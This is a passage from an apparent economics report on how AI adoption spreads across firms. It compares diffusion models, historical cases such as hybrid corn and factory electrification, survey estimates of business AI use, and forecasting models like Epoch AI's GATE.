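This produces an S-curve if most firms are of middling size. The falling threshold first reaches a few very large firms, then the crowd in the middle, and finally the small ones. Suppose that the logarithm of firm size has a logistic distribution with mean μ and spread λ, and that the threshold falls at rate g. The share of adopters is then exactly logistic:

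P = σ((μ − ln s*)/λ), with r = g/λ

Here σ is the logistic function. With λ at 0.8, a firm at the 90th percentile of size is about 34 times as large as one at the 10th. A threshold that falls by 30% a year takes ten years to fall 34-fold, so diffusion from 10% to 90% also takes ten years.

### Telling the explanations apart

| Model | Why firms wait | What would speed up adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | They haven't learned from a user | Demonstrations, and staff who move between firms |
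| Bass | Neither publicity nor users have persuaded them | Advertising at first, contact with users later |
| Threshold | The technology doesn't pay for them yet | Lower prices, better products, higher wages |

All of these models can fit a rising share of adopters about equally well, so the rise isn't enough to identify the right one. David shows that competition can also produce a logistic curve, even if no firm ever changes its methods. If the output of firms using a new technology grows 10 percentage points a year faster than that of their rivals, the ratio between the two grows at about 10% a year. The firms using the technology would then take about 44 years to go from 10% to 90% of the market.

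Other evidence can distinguish between the explanations. If adoption jumps after a price cut and large firms go first, costs probably matter most. If firms of any size adopt soon after their neighbours or suppliers do, imitation is more likely. Lack of awareness is unlikely to be holding back AI, because most managers have surely heard of it. Far fewer know how to reorganise an accounts department around it, and that knowledge may well spread through contact between firms.

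### Hybrid corn

In *Hybrid Corn*, the classic study of diffusion, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the use of hybrid seed in American states and farming districts. He summarized the differences between places by the date when diffusion began, its speed and its ceiling. Griliches (1960) reported similar curves for farm machines such as corn pickers and balers. In the late 1930s, Iowa's farmers increased the hybrid share of their corn planting from about 10% to about 90% in four or five years, which implies a logistic growth rate, r, of around 1 per year.

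Griliches explained the curves by profit. Hybrids had to suit the local soil and climate, so seed companies first developed them for areas where they expected to sell the most. Once suitable seed was available, farmers switched faster where it raised their profits more. Rural sociologists objected that farmers also cared about how well hybrids fitted their habits and who told them about the hybrids. Griliches replied that these factors affected profit, or farmers' view of it, and so were not a rival explanation.

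David thinks this reply weakened the original argument. Farmers who grew hybrids needed fertiliser, more water, weed control and enough credit to survive a bad harvest. Hybrids were therefore more profitable on some farms than on others, and a well-informed farmer could sensibly refuse them.

David also warns that the measured speed of diffusion depends on how broad a population you measure. Suppose two regions of equal size each take five years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, but one starts ten years after the other. Their combined adoption takes about 13 years to make the same rise, with a pause at 50%. If AI spread through software companies first and hospitals a decade later, a similar pause in the national figures could be mistaken for a limit on adoption.

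A good fit also does not show that adoption must follow the curve. Griliches later wrote that time in this model was "essentially exogenous", meaning that the curve rises as the years pass, whatever happens to prices or the technology.

### How long countries take to start

Countries also differ in when they adopt a technology. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated the lag between invention and adoption for 15 technologies in up to 166 countries. They inferred the date of adoption from the shape of later growth in use, which is steep at first and then flattens. Steam and motor ships were first patented in the United States in 1788, and they estimated that the United States adopted them in 1813 and Nigeria in 1959.

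The average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption was 47 years, and the median was 35. In the version Comin and Hobijn published in 2010, the average is 45. Lags were 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. However, about a third of the estimates were too imprecise or implausible to use. The implausible ones put adoption more than ten years before the invention.

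Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Some of their averages are:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Spindles for spinning | 1779 | 117 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
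| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The most recent figures exaggerate how much adoption has sped up. The data end in 2023, so no country could have a 4G lag of more than 14 years, whereas the lag for a technology from 1779 could run to two centuries. The 4G figure also counts everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it, and a few phone companies can expand coverage quickly. Solar power and electric cars show that a recent invention can still spread slowly, as you would expect from a threshold model if the invention stays expensive for decades.

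The lag before adoption is also a poor guide to how much people use a technology afterwards. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that diffusion does not follow a logistic curve when the measure includes intensity of use. The share of homes with electricity cannot exceed 100%, but each home can keep adding appliances. Similarly, the use of AI could keep growing rapidly after nearly every firm has adopted it.

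### Why factories took decades to electrify

Reorganising work can take longer than buying the technology. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American factories moved from this system to a separate electric motor for each machine between 1880 and 1930.

Many factories first used electric motors to turn sections of the old drive shafts, which left the layout almost unchanged and saved relatively little. With a motor on each machine, a factory could arrange its machines in the order of the work, usually on one floor, and stop one department without stopping the rest. It could also use a lighter building, since the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. But replacing a steam-powered plant that still worked was seldom profitable, as David and Wright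 (2003) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*. Many firms made the full change only when they built new plants in the 1920s.

Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. A logistic curve through these points has a growth rate, r, of about 0.15 a year, so the share would take roughly 30 years to rise from 10% to 90%. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than one percentage point a year faster than the capital and labour used to produce it. From 1919 to 1929, the difference was more than five percentage points a year.

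David and Wright attribute only part of the surge to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to save labour and keep experienced workers.

Later research has challenged the idea that the gains from electrification came slowly. *Powering Up Productivity* used data on American industries by county from 1890 to 1940 and found that electricity raised labour productivity quickly and lastingly. Both accounts can be partly right, since a factory may benefit soon after it electrifies while national productivity rises slowly because most factories haven't done so. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared five countries, including Britain and Japan, and found no general productivity bonus from electric power.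 The American surge of the 1920s is therefore an uncertain guide to how AI will affect productivity in other countries.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that firms adopting a major technology spend heavily on training and new procedures. This spending is an investment, but the statistics record most of its cost and little of its value.

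Suppose a firm's staff produce $10 million of goods a year. For one year, a tenth of them stop making goods and redesign the work, which creates $1 million of lasting know-how. After that, the know-how adds $200,000 of output a year.

| | Before | Redesign year | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | $10 million | $9 million | $10.2 million |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 102 |
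| Productivity with know-how counted | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Measured productivity dips and then rises above its old level, which gives the J shape. It is too high in the last column because the statistics include the return on the know-how but not its cost. A real redesign may also make the firm more efficient, which would raise the last row too.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate this hidden investment. If investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets, part of the difference may be know-how. With investments linked to software, computers and research included, US productivity was an estimated 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. If so, official figures understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The effect of AI was still small. The method depends on investors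 valuing firms correctly, because a stock-market bubble in AI would look like a rise in know-how.

Weak productivity figures in the early years of AI are therefore poor evidence either that it doesn't work or that a boom is coming, because a firm's productivity dips at first whether its project later succeeds or fails.

### When AI is cheaper than a worker

In January 2024, Maja Svanberg and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the threshold idea to computer vision, software that interprets images. Their study, *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated that at the costs of the time, US firms would save money by replacing workers in only 23% of the work suitable for computer vision, measured by wages.

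In one study's example, a small bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,400 a year, much less than a custom system would cost. The researchers projected that even if costs halved every year, machines would not be cheaper than workers for half of the vision tasks in the study until 2026.

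That study is now mainly of historical interest, because general models can interpret many images without custom training. The saving is $2,880 per baker, so a system costing $100,000 a year would break even only at a bakery with at least 35 bakers. If a general model and a camera cost $2,000 a year, a single baker would be enough. Both prices are invented, but they illustrate how a fall in fixed costs helps small firms most. The bakery would still have to find a use for the time it saved, because freeing 6% of each baker's time doesn't by itself reduce wage costs.

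### Whether rising computing costs will stop substitution

*The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a February note for the trading firm Citadel Securities (Flight, 2026), argues that automation could limit itself. Replacing office workers would take far more computing power than AI uses now. The extra demand would raise the price of computing, and firms would keep their workers wherever AI then cost more. Flight calls this limit "a natural economic boundary".

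High computing prices could plausibly discourage firms from automating, but this limits the pace of automation more than its final extent. If firms hold back, demand for computing stops growing and prices stop rising. Once companies build more data centres or make models more efficient, the next set of tasks becomes worth automating.

Flight (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, added in April that the computing needed for a task rises with the square of its complexity, because an agent keeps rereading a growing record of its own work. If complexity rises in step with length, a task twice as long needs four times the computing but only twice the wages. At a given price of computing, people would then be cheaper for tasks beyond a certain length, but a 40% price cut would extend that length by two-thirds. Agents can also avoid some of the rereading by summarising their work or dividing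 it up.

The same note cites Uber's technology chief, who said in April that the company had already exceeded its expected AI budget. If that budget was for the whole year, Uber was spending about 3.5 times as fast as planned. The company underestimated how much it would use AI, but the work may still have been worth what it cost.

Prices over the following summer did not fit the February argument well. In August, Flight (2026) reported in *Elastic Expectations* that the usage-weighted average price of tokens had fallen 40% since the end of June. In July, AI spending per employee rose 9% at the median firm and 49% among the top 1% of firms. Use was therefore growing quickly while tokens became cheaper. The rental price of Nvidia's H100 chips had recovered somewhat since June but was still, by one measure, about 30% below its May peak.

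This is evidence from a few months, and part of the fall in the average may come from customers switching to cheaper models. Flight also points out that the price that matters is the cost of a useful piece of work. If a person checks every result and the system retries after each failure, that cost is:

(cost of an attempt + cost of a check) / success rate

Suppose each attempt at a task costs $10 and checking the result costs $20. If the system succeeds 46% of the time, as OpenAI's agents did in October on research tasks of two to four hours, each success costs about $65. Cutting the price of computing by 40% lowers that to $57, while doubling the success rate lowers it to $33.

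## How far AI has spread across firms and sectors

Recent estimates of the share of firms that use AI range from under 20% to nearly 90%, mostly because researchers count different firms and define use differently. Estimates of AI's effects on those firms vary much less, and most are small so far.

### Why published adoption rates differ

At the low end, a US Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia over the same months and found that 69% of firms were using AI. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) uses payment data from companies whose spending Ramp manages, and 50.4% of these businesses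 paid for AI in March. At the high end, 88% of participants in McKinsey's 2025 global survey said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. A Federal Reserve (2026) note adds estimates from a population survey and from the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives.

| Source | Who is counted | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US firms, each counted once | AI in a business function | 18% |
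| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US firms, weighted by employment | AI in a business function | 32% |
| Federal Reserve, population survey | US labour force | Generative AI | 41% |
| Ramp | US businesses that use Ramp | Paying for AI | 50% |
| Federal Reserve, executive survey | US firms, weighted by employment | Generative AI | 54% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | Any AI | 69% |
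| Federal Reserve, executive survey | US firms, weighted by employment | Any AI | 78% |
| McKinsey | Participants in a global survey | Regular use in at least one function | 88% |

Weighting by employment gives roughly the share of people who work at a firm that uses AI. According to TechInformed, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but have 56.2% of the jobs, while firms with fewer than 50 make up 95% of firms and have 26.6% of the jobs. Suppose that 17% of small firms, 32% of medium-sized ones and 37% of large ones use AI, which is close to the Census Bureau's figures. The two averages are then:

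By firm: 0.95 × 17% + 0.041 × 32% + 0.009 × 37% ≈ 18%

By employment: 0.266 × 17% + 0.172 × 32% + 0.562 × 37% ≈ 31%

This difference, which TechInformed uses to help reconcile the 18% with the 78%, explains only a small part of the gap. The Census Bureau's employment-weighted figure is 32%, so the other 46 points must come from differences in the questions, samples and respondents.

The Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks, according to the notes to Poleg's data dashboard. It previously asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. Grundy and Breaux (2026), in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, date the change to 17 November 2025. A chart that joins the two series shows a jump caused by the new wording rather than by a rise in AI use.

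Part of the gap in AI adoption between large and small firms comes from how surveys define an adopter. A firm counts as a user even if only one employee uses AI, so large firms are more likely to qualify. If every employee has an independent 2% chance of using AI, a firm with five employees has about a 10% chance of containing at least one user, and a firm with 250 has about a 99% chance. Your AI Reference's *Census data shows AI adoption gap between large and small U.S. firms* (2026) reports a similar warning from the Federal Reserve note.

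Ramp's measure misses free tools and AI built into other software. In the UK government's survey of early 2025, 27% of the businesses that used AI had spent nothing on it in 2024. Even so, Ramp's rate is more than double the Census Bureau's, which suggests that its customers are unusually keen on technology. Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) puts the rate at 80% among customers backed by venture capital.

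Estimates of AI use vary widely even within one country. For the United Kingdom in 2026, the government's main survey found that 32% of businesses used AI. The government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found 41%, but only among the 86% of businesses that handle digitised data. If the others use no AI, that is 35% of all businesses. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports a survey in which 21% of micro and small businesses used AI regularly and 6% had embedded it in daily work across the business. These figures could all be right, since they cover different groups of businesses and different levels of use.

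### Differences by sector, size and country

The table's US figures for firms come from the Census Bureau, via its working paper and Your AI Reference. The UK figures for firms come from the government survey published in October 2026, as reported in Ingham (2026), *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. The last row comes from research that the ONS, the UK's statistics office, cites for its comparable data across countries.

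| Group | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 18% | 32% |
| Information and communication | 40% | 61% |
| Finance | 34% | 39% |
| Real estate | – | 45% |
| Business services | – | 39% |
| Large firms | 37% | 52% |
| Firms with fewer than five employees | under 20% | – |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 43% | 36% |

American workers lead British ones in the last row, although British firms seem far ahead of American firms in the rows above. The worker figures are the better comparison because the two firm surveys differ too much. The UK survey's first wave left out businesses with fewer than five employees, which are the least likely to use AI, and it counted pilots as use. Workers in France, Germany and Italy use generative AI less than British ones. Across the OECD's mostly rich member countries, an average of 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from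 8.7% in 2023.

The ranking of sectors is more reliable, since information businesses rank first in both countries. Adoption reaches 50% to 60% at very large US firms in information, professional services and finance. About nine in ten British businesses in construction, transport, and hotels and catering neither used AI in early 2025 nor planned to. Much of their work is physical, so chatbots can help only with the office work.

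AI adoption also hardly grew among US firms with fewer than 20 workers between December 2025 and May 2026. According to Poleg, roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI in August. Because most firms are small, the national rate was probably still not much above 20%. US firms had expected it to reach 22% by the middle of the year.

Price alone is unlikely to explain why small firms lag, because a basic subscription costs little and the price is per user. In *More than Just Plug & Play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that British firms that were good at setting targets were more likely to adopt AI. Organisational capital, meaning a firm's management practices and ways of working, was more strongly linked to the adoption of AI than to the adoption of other technologies. These are correlations, and well-run firms may be quicker to try anything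 new. But the comparison with other technologies suggests that adopting AI depends more on a firm's organisation than adopting most software does.

### How much adopters use AI

More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI themselves in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Most respondents were chief executives and finance chiefs, so the average is weak evidence of how much programmers use AI, since they may have an AI agent running all day.

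Most firms that use AI also use it for only a few purposes. In the Census Bureau's data, 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. In Britain, many more businesses now use AI, but adopters have widened their use very slowly. *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the share of businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 12% in 2023 to 35% in 2026. *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI* (Hale, 2026) reports that the average number of AI tools per adopter rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 over the same period. Together, these figures imply that the number of tools in use per 100 businesses rose from about 17 to 56. It would have reached 49 even if adopters still averaged 1.4 tools, so most of the increase came from more businesses adopting AI.

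Spending reflects big changes in how heavily people use AI tools, which a count of tools can miss, and it is extremely uneven. TechInformed reports that among businesses using Ramp, the median adopter spent $12 per employee a month and the top 1% spent $7,401. The median wouldn't cover a $20 chatbot subscription for every employee, while $7,401 is comparable to a salary and probably reflects software companies that run coding agents continuously or sell products built on AI models.

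Ramp has started to put more weight on spending per employee because, according to its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%". Ramp's own data suggest a slower rise. The share rose from 35% in March 2025 to 50.4% a year later, and a logistic curve through those two points with a ceiling of 100% doesn't reach 90% until the summer of 2029. Ramp's figure of 56% for July 2026 is close to that curve, although Ramp had changed its method by then.

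### Effects on jobs and productivity

In the four-country survey, more than 90% of executives reported that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee. The Census Bureau found AI-related job cuts in only 2% of firms, and 66% of adopters used AI solely to augment tasks. Since 18% of US firms had adopted AI, even if every other adopter had automated something, they would make up about 6% of US firms.

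*AI Adoption Research* (2026), an early 2025 survey from DSIT, then the UK's technology ministry, found that 56% of adopters had seen their employees' overall productivity rise. This looks much more positive than the executives' responses. At most 11% of the executives reported an effect on productivity, or 16% of adopters if all of them were at firms that use AI.

The two surveys' findings are closer on financial effects. Only 12% of DSIT's adopters said their revenue had increased since they adopted AI, and 77% saw no change. Writing emails faster doesn't by itself raise an office's sales per employee. The person responsible for technology at each firm answered DSIT's survey, and that person may have chosen the software and may want it to look successful.

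Over the next three years, the executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. US employees, by contrast, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. The executives predict that the share of firms using AI will rise only from 69% to 75%, so they must expect most of the effects they forecast to come from firms that already use AI getting much more out of it.

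### Two curves through the same UK data

The UK government published its second survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, on 29 October 2026. Ingham reports that the share of businesses using AI had risen from 16% to 32%. Half of the adopters said their productivity had increased, down from 56% a year earlier, and they described the gain as modest.

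That drop is only slightly larger than sampling error could produce, and at least half of the businesses using AI in 2026 had started since the first survey. If 56% of early adopters still reported gains and 44% of new ones did, the average would be 50% without any business's results getting worse. The share of all businesses reporting a gain rose from 9% to 16%.

The two surveys are similar enough to compare. Both interviewed businesses by telephone at about the same time of year, 3,500 in the first survey and 3,503 in the second. The industry groups changed, so the first survey has no directly comparable figure for the 45% in real estate. Only 9% of the businesses contacted for the first survey completed an interview. Firms interested in technology may have been more willing to take part, although the interviewers avoided mentioning AI in their introduction. Such a bias would distort the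 estimated level of adoption more than its growth, provided it was the same in both surveys.

A forecaster might now fit a logistic curve to the two points. For a ceiling K and shares P₁ and P₂ one year apart, the growth rate is:

r = ln[P₂/(K − P₂)] − ln[P₁/(K − P₁)]

With a ceiling of 100%, r is 0.90 and adoption reaches 90% after another 3.3 years, in mid-2029. With a ceiling of 50%, r is 1.33 and adoption reaches 45%, nine-tenths of its ceiling, within 15 months. Both curves and a straight line pass exactly through the data.

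| Early in the year | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2026 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 2027 | 54% | 44% | 48% |
| 2028 | 74% | 48% | 64% |
| 2029 | 88% | 49% | 80% |

The next survey could distinguish between the two logistic curves, because ten points is far more than the sampling error of 3,500 interviews. But this works only if the ceiling stays fixed, and British businesses' answers suggest it is rising. In 2025, 51% said AI was not relevant to them, implying a ceiling of 49%. A year later, only 38% said so, implying a ceiling of 62%. Some of these businesses probably changed their minds because AI had improved or because they had seen a competitor use it.

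Longer series also suggest slower growth. With a ceiling of 100%, the ONS's rise from 12% to 35% in three years gives an r of about 0.46, and the OECD average gives 0.49. At those rates, going from 10% to 90% takes nine or ten years, rather than the five implied by the government's survey. Adoption may have sped up recently, or the survey's 16% may have been too low. Coyle and colleagues found in another official survey that 24% of businesses with fewer than ten employees used AI in 2025, while DSIT's figure for businesses with five to nine was 14%.

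### What firms say is holding them back

Lack of skills was the largest barrier in the 2026 survey. Ingham reports that 67% of adopters and 78% of businesses planning to adopt cited limited skills, expertise or understanding of what AI could do for them. Among non-adopters, 65% saw no clear business case or proven return.

The 2025 survey has a fuller ranking, but it is easy to misread. DSIT calls ethical concerns the most significant barrier because 80% of the businesses that mentioned them rated them as significant. However, only 22% of businesses mentioned them at all. Multiplying the two shares gives the percentage of all businesses for which each barrier was significant:

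| Barrier | Mentioned it | Of those, rated it significant | Share of all businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identified use for AI | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Lack of tools or platforms | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Too complex to integrate and scale | 29% | 70% | 20% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |
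| Complex or missing data | 21% | 70% | 15% |

By this measure, ethical concerns fall to sixth place. Regulation and data, which many forecasters expect to slow automation, each matter to no more than a fifth of businesses. But the survey asked what prevents firms from adopting AI, and a firm can draft an advertisement with a chatbot without a licence or clean records. It may face those barriers only when it tries to automate a whole process. Among businesses planning to adopt AI, 43% mentioned unclear regulation, compared with 28% of all businesses. The survey also left out education and health care, and health care has some of the strictest rules.

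A roofing company that reports "no identified use" for AI may be right that AI has little to offer it yet, but an accountant who gives the same answer may not have looked. Better AI would help the roofing company, while the accountant needs information or an example to copy. Several businesses with no plans to adopt AI told DSIT's interviewers that they wanted to see it succeed at a similar business first, which fits the imitation model of diffusion.

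### Faster access than computers, slow reorganisation

People have adopted generative AI much faster than they adopted computers. In the US Current Population Survey, about 25% of workers used a computer at work in 1984 and 47% in 1993, 12 years after IBM launched its first personal computer. Within three years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 41% of the labour force used generative AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, also found that uptake was faster than for the internet. About 40% of working-age Americans used generative AI after two years, compared with 20% for the internet after the same length of time.

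The comparison is slightly biased in AI's favor, because an office in 1984 had to buy computers before anyone could use them. ChatGPT was free to try and ran on computers and internet connections that firms already had. These advantages explain why access spread so quickly, but they are no reason to expect firms to redesign their work faster than they did for computers.

In DSIT's first survey, 75% of businesses using AI to process or generate text had used it for no more than a year or were still running a pilot. Only 7% of adopters, or about 1% of all businesses, used AI agents. Among businesses using AI, 67% said people contributed significantly to its output or checked it significantly. Only 14% of businesses in the 2026 survey considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations.

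The Census Bureau's working paper offers some evidence that reorganisation affects jobs more than access to AI. US firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report job cuts. Once the researchers accounted for those two factors, the number of tasks for which workers used AI had no significant link to cuts. This doesn't prove that reorganisation causes the cuts, because firms that already planned to cut staff may also invest the most in AI. But the pattern fits the history of factory electrification. A survey that only records whether a firm uses AI would miss this reorganisation.

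## Models that combine capability, data, regulation and adoption

Forecasters combine the limits on automation mainly by multiplying shares, adding up delays, or assuming that automation can proceed only as fast as the scarcest input allows. The same improvement, such as faster approval, can have a large effect under one of these rules and none under another.

### Three rules and when they disagree

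Suppose AI can do 60% of the tasks in an industry, the law permits machines to do 80%, and firms with 30% of the work have adopted AI. Multiplying the shares gives 14.4% of tasks automated. If the smallest share alone determines how much is automated, the result is 30%.

Multiplication is correct if the three shares are unrelated, so that adopters have the same mix of tasks as everyone else. The minimum is correct if firms adopt AI only where it works and the law allows it. The overlap can't be larger than the smallest share, so the minimum is also an upper bound. If the adopters had only tasks that AI can't do, nothing would be automated. Firms probably adopt AI first where it is useful to them, which would put the true share between 14.4% and 30%.

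If the law began to permit everything, the product would rise to 18%, while the minimum would stay at 30%.

Adding delays predicts when automation happens rather than how much of it there is. Suppose a hospital supplier needs two years to collect data, four to get approval and five to reorganise its customers' work. These steps take 11 years one after another, but only five if they all start at once, because the total is then the length of the longest step. If the regulator decided a year sooner, the supplier would save a year in the first case and nothing in the second. All three rules identify the same obstacle only when a single limit remains.

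### Two kinds of work that become feasible on the same day

In this invented example, AI becomes able to do certain office work and certain clinical work on the same day. The office work needs no approval, and adoption grows at r = 0.9. The clinical work waits four years for approval, after which adoption grows at r = 0.44. In both, 10% of firms adopt as soon as they may, and the rest follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Going from 10% to 50% takes ln(9)/r years, half the time from 10% to 90%:

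Office work: 2.2/0.9 ≈ 2.4 years

Clinical work: 4 + 2.2/0.44 ≈ 9 years

| Change | Time saved, office work | Time saved, clinical work |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable a year earlier | 1 year | 1 year |
| Approval takes two years instead of four | 0 | 2 years |
| Adoption grows twice as fast (r doubles) | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 30% of firms adopt at once instead of 10% | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |

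The last row suggests that hospitals that train staff and connect their records during the four-year wait could bring the halfway point forward more than a regulator could by halving the wait.

If AI becomes capable of the clinical work a year earlier, the work is automated a year earlier only if the approval process also starts a year earlier. If a law sets a fixed date, as the European Union did for its high-risk rules, the earlier capability may not speed up automation at all.

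If the office work and the clinical work are equally large, overall AI adoption reaches 50% after 4.6 years. By then, adoption is 87% in the office work and 13% in the clinical work, so the overall figure is far from the rate in either.

### From investment to automation in Epoch AI's GATE

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), is the most detailed public model of how investment leads to automation. It represents a world economy that divides its output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research into better hardware and software.

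AI investment produces effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. If a better algorithm trains the same model with a tenth of the calculations, effective compute rises tenfold. Growth in effective compute is limited because each research discovery makes the next one harder, and expanding the stock of chips quickly raises the cost per chip.

A simple function then turns effective compute, C, into the share of tasks that AI can do:

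f(C) = f₀, if C is at most T/10^Δ

f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀)·(1 − log₁₀(T/C)/Δ), if C is between T/10^Δ and T

f(C) = 1, if C is above T

C is the size of the largest training run, adjusted upwards for the extra compute a model can use while working on a task. T is the effective compute needed to automate everything, and f₀ is the share of tasks already automated at the start. Δ is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute between the point where AI begins to automate more than f₀ and full automation.

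If f₀ is 4% and Δ is 8, for example, every tenfold increase in effective compute raises the share by 12 percentage points. With one tenfold increase a year, the share would rise in a straight line for eight years and stop abruptly at 100%. GATE therefore contains no S-curve of capability. It assumes a ceiling of 100%, and nobody knows the true values of T and Δ.

Next, the model converts the computing power assigned to each task into "digital workers", the number of people who would be needed to do the same amount of that task. It adds these to the human workers and combines all tasks into one labour input:

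Labour input = (∫₀¹ (Lᵢ + Nᵢ)^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ below 0

Lᵢ is the number of people on task i and Nᵢ the number of digital workers. The parameter ρ determines how strongly the remaining human tasks limit total output. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the scarcest task alone determines output, and as ρ approaches zero, the tasks' contributions are multiplied together. GATE's default of −0.65 is between these two limits.

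If AI supplies unlimited labour for a share f of tasks and people move to the remaining tasks, the labour input grows by a factor of (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1). If people can't change tasks, it grows by a factor of only (1 − f)^(1/ρ).

| Share of tasks automated | Labour input if people move | Labour input if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |

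If the scarcest task alone determined output and workers could not move between tasks, the last column would be 1 in every row. With the default ρ, the economy can grow a great deal while people still do most tasks. It then reinvests part of the extra output in AI, which raises effective compute again.

### What GATE predicts and what it leaves out

In the default simulation in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the world economy grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of tasks. The simulation also puts growth in 2027 at 23%, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

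The investment figures are just as unrealistic. GATE's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The model has a single planner who invests for everyone's benefit and knows that full automation will come. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so the planner will spend enormous sums to automate their work sooner.

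Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the growth rates in the model by adding three optional frictions. Investors in the model are unsure whether AI can ever do more than 30% of tasks, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, and workers can't move to new tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. The frictions reduce growth much less than you might expect, but none of them is a delay between developing a capable system and using it.

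Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that GATE leaves out the production of data, which "could lead to overly optimistic automation timelines". They also leave rules that restrict the automation of certain occupations, such as lawyers and judges, to possible later versions. Potlogea and Ho report the criticism that the model doesn't explicitly include diffusion or the robots needed for manual work. GATE's results therefore roughly show what would happen if the supply of computing were almost the only limit on automation. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), advises readers to treat the model's results as qualitative.

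Models don't have to omit data, since Farboodi, Koh and Xia built an economic model around it. But their model also leaves out regulators and slow adopters.

### Models in which the weakest part decides

*International Futures*, a forecasting system at the University of Denver, is an early example of a model that uses the scarcest-input rule. *Modeling Artificial Intelligence and Exploring its Impact* (Scott, Solórzano and colleagues, 2017) added six indices of specialised AI to the system, covering computer vision, machine learning, language processing, robotics, reasoning and the Internet of Things (networks of connected devices). Each index starts at a score based on the technology's performance, funding and research output, and grows at its own rate towards 10.

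In the model, general AI arrives when all six indices approach 10, so the date depends on the slowest index, which was reasoning. The central forecast for general AI was 2040 to 2050.

A forecast of this kind is very sensitive to the growth rate of one component. With invented rates as an example, an index that starts at 2 takes 33 years to reach 10 if it grows 5% a year and 21 years if it grows 8%, so a small error in the rate can move the date by more than a decade. A forecaster can also choose the wrong bottleneck. Reasoning has improved quickly since the first reasoning models of 2024, while robot developers still lack data, so a forecaster today might well expect robotics to be the slowest component.

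Scott and colleagues combined several AI capabilities in their model but left AI's economic effects and the speed of business adoption for later work.

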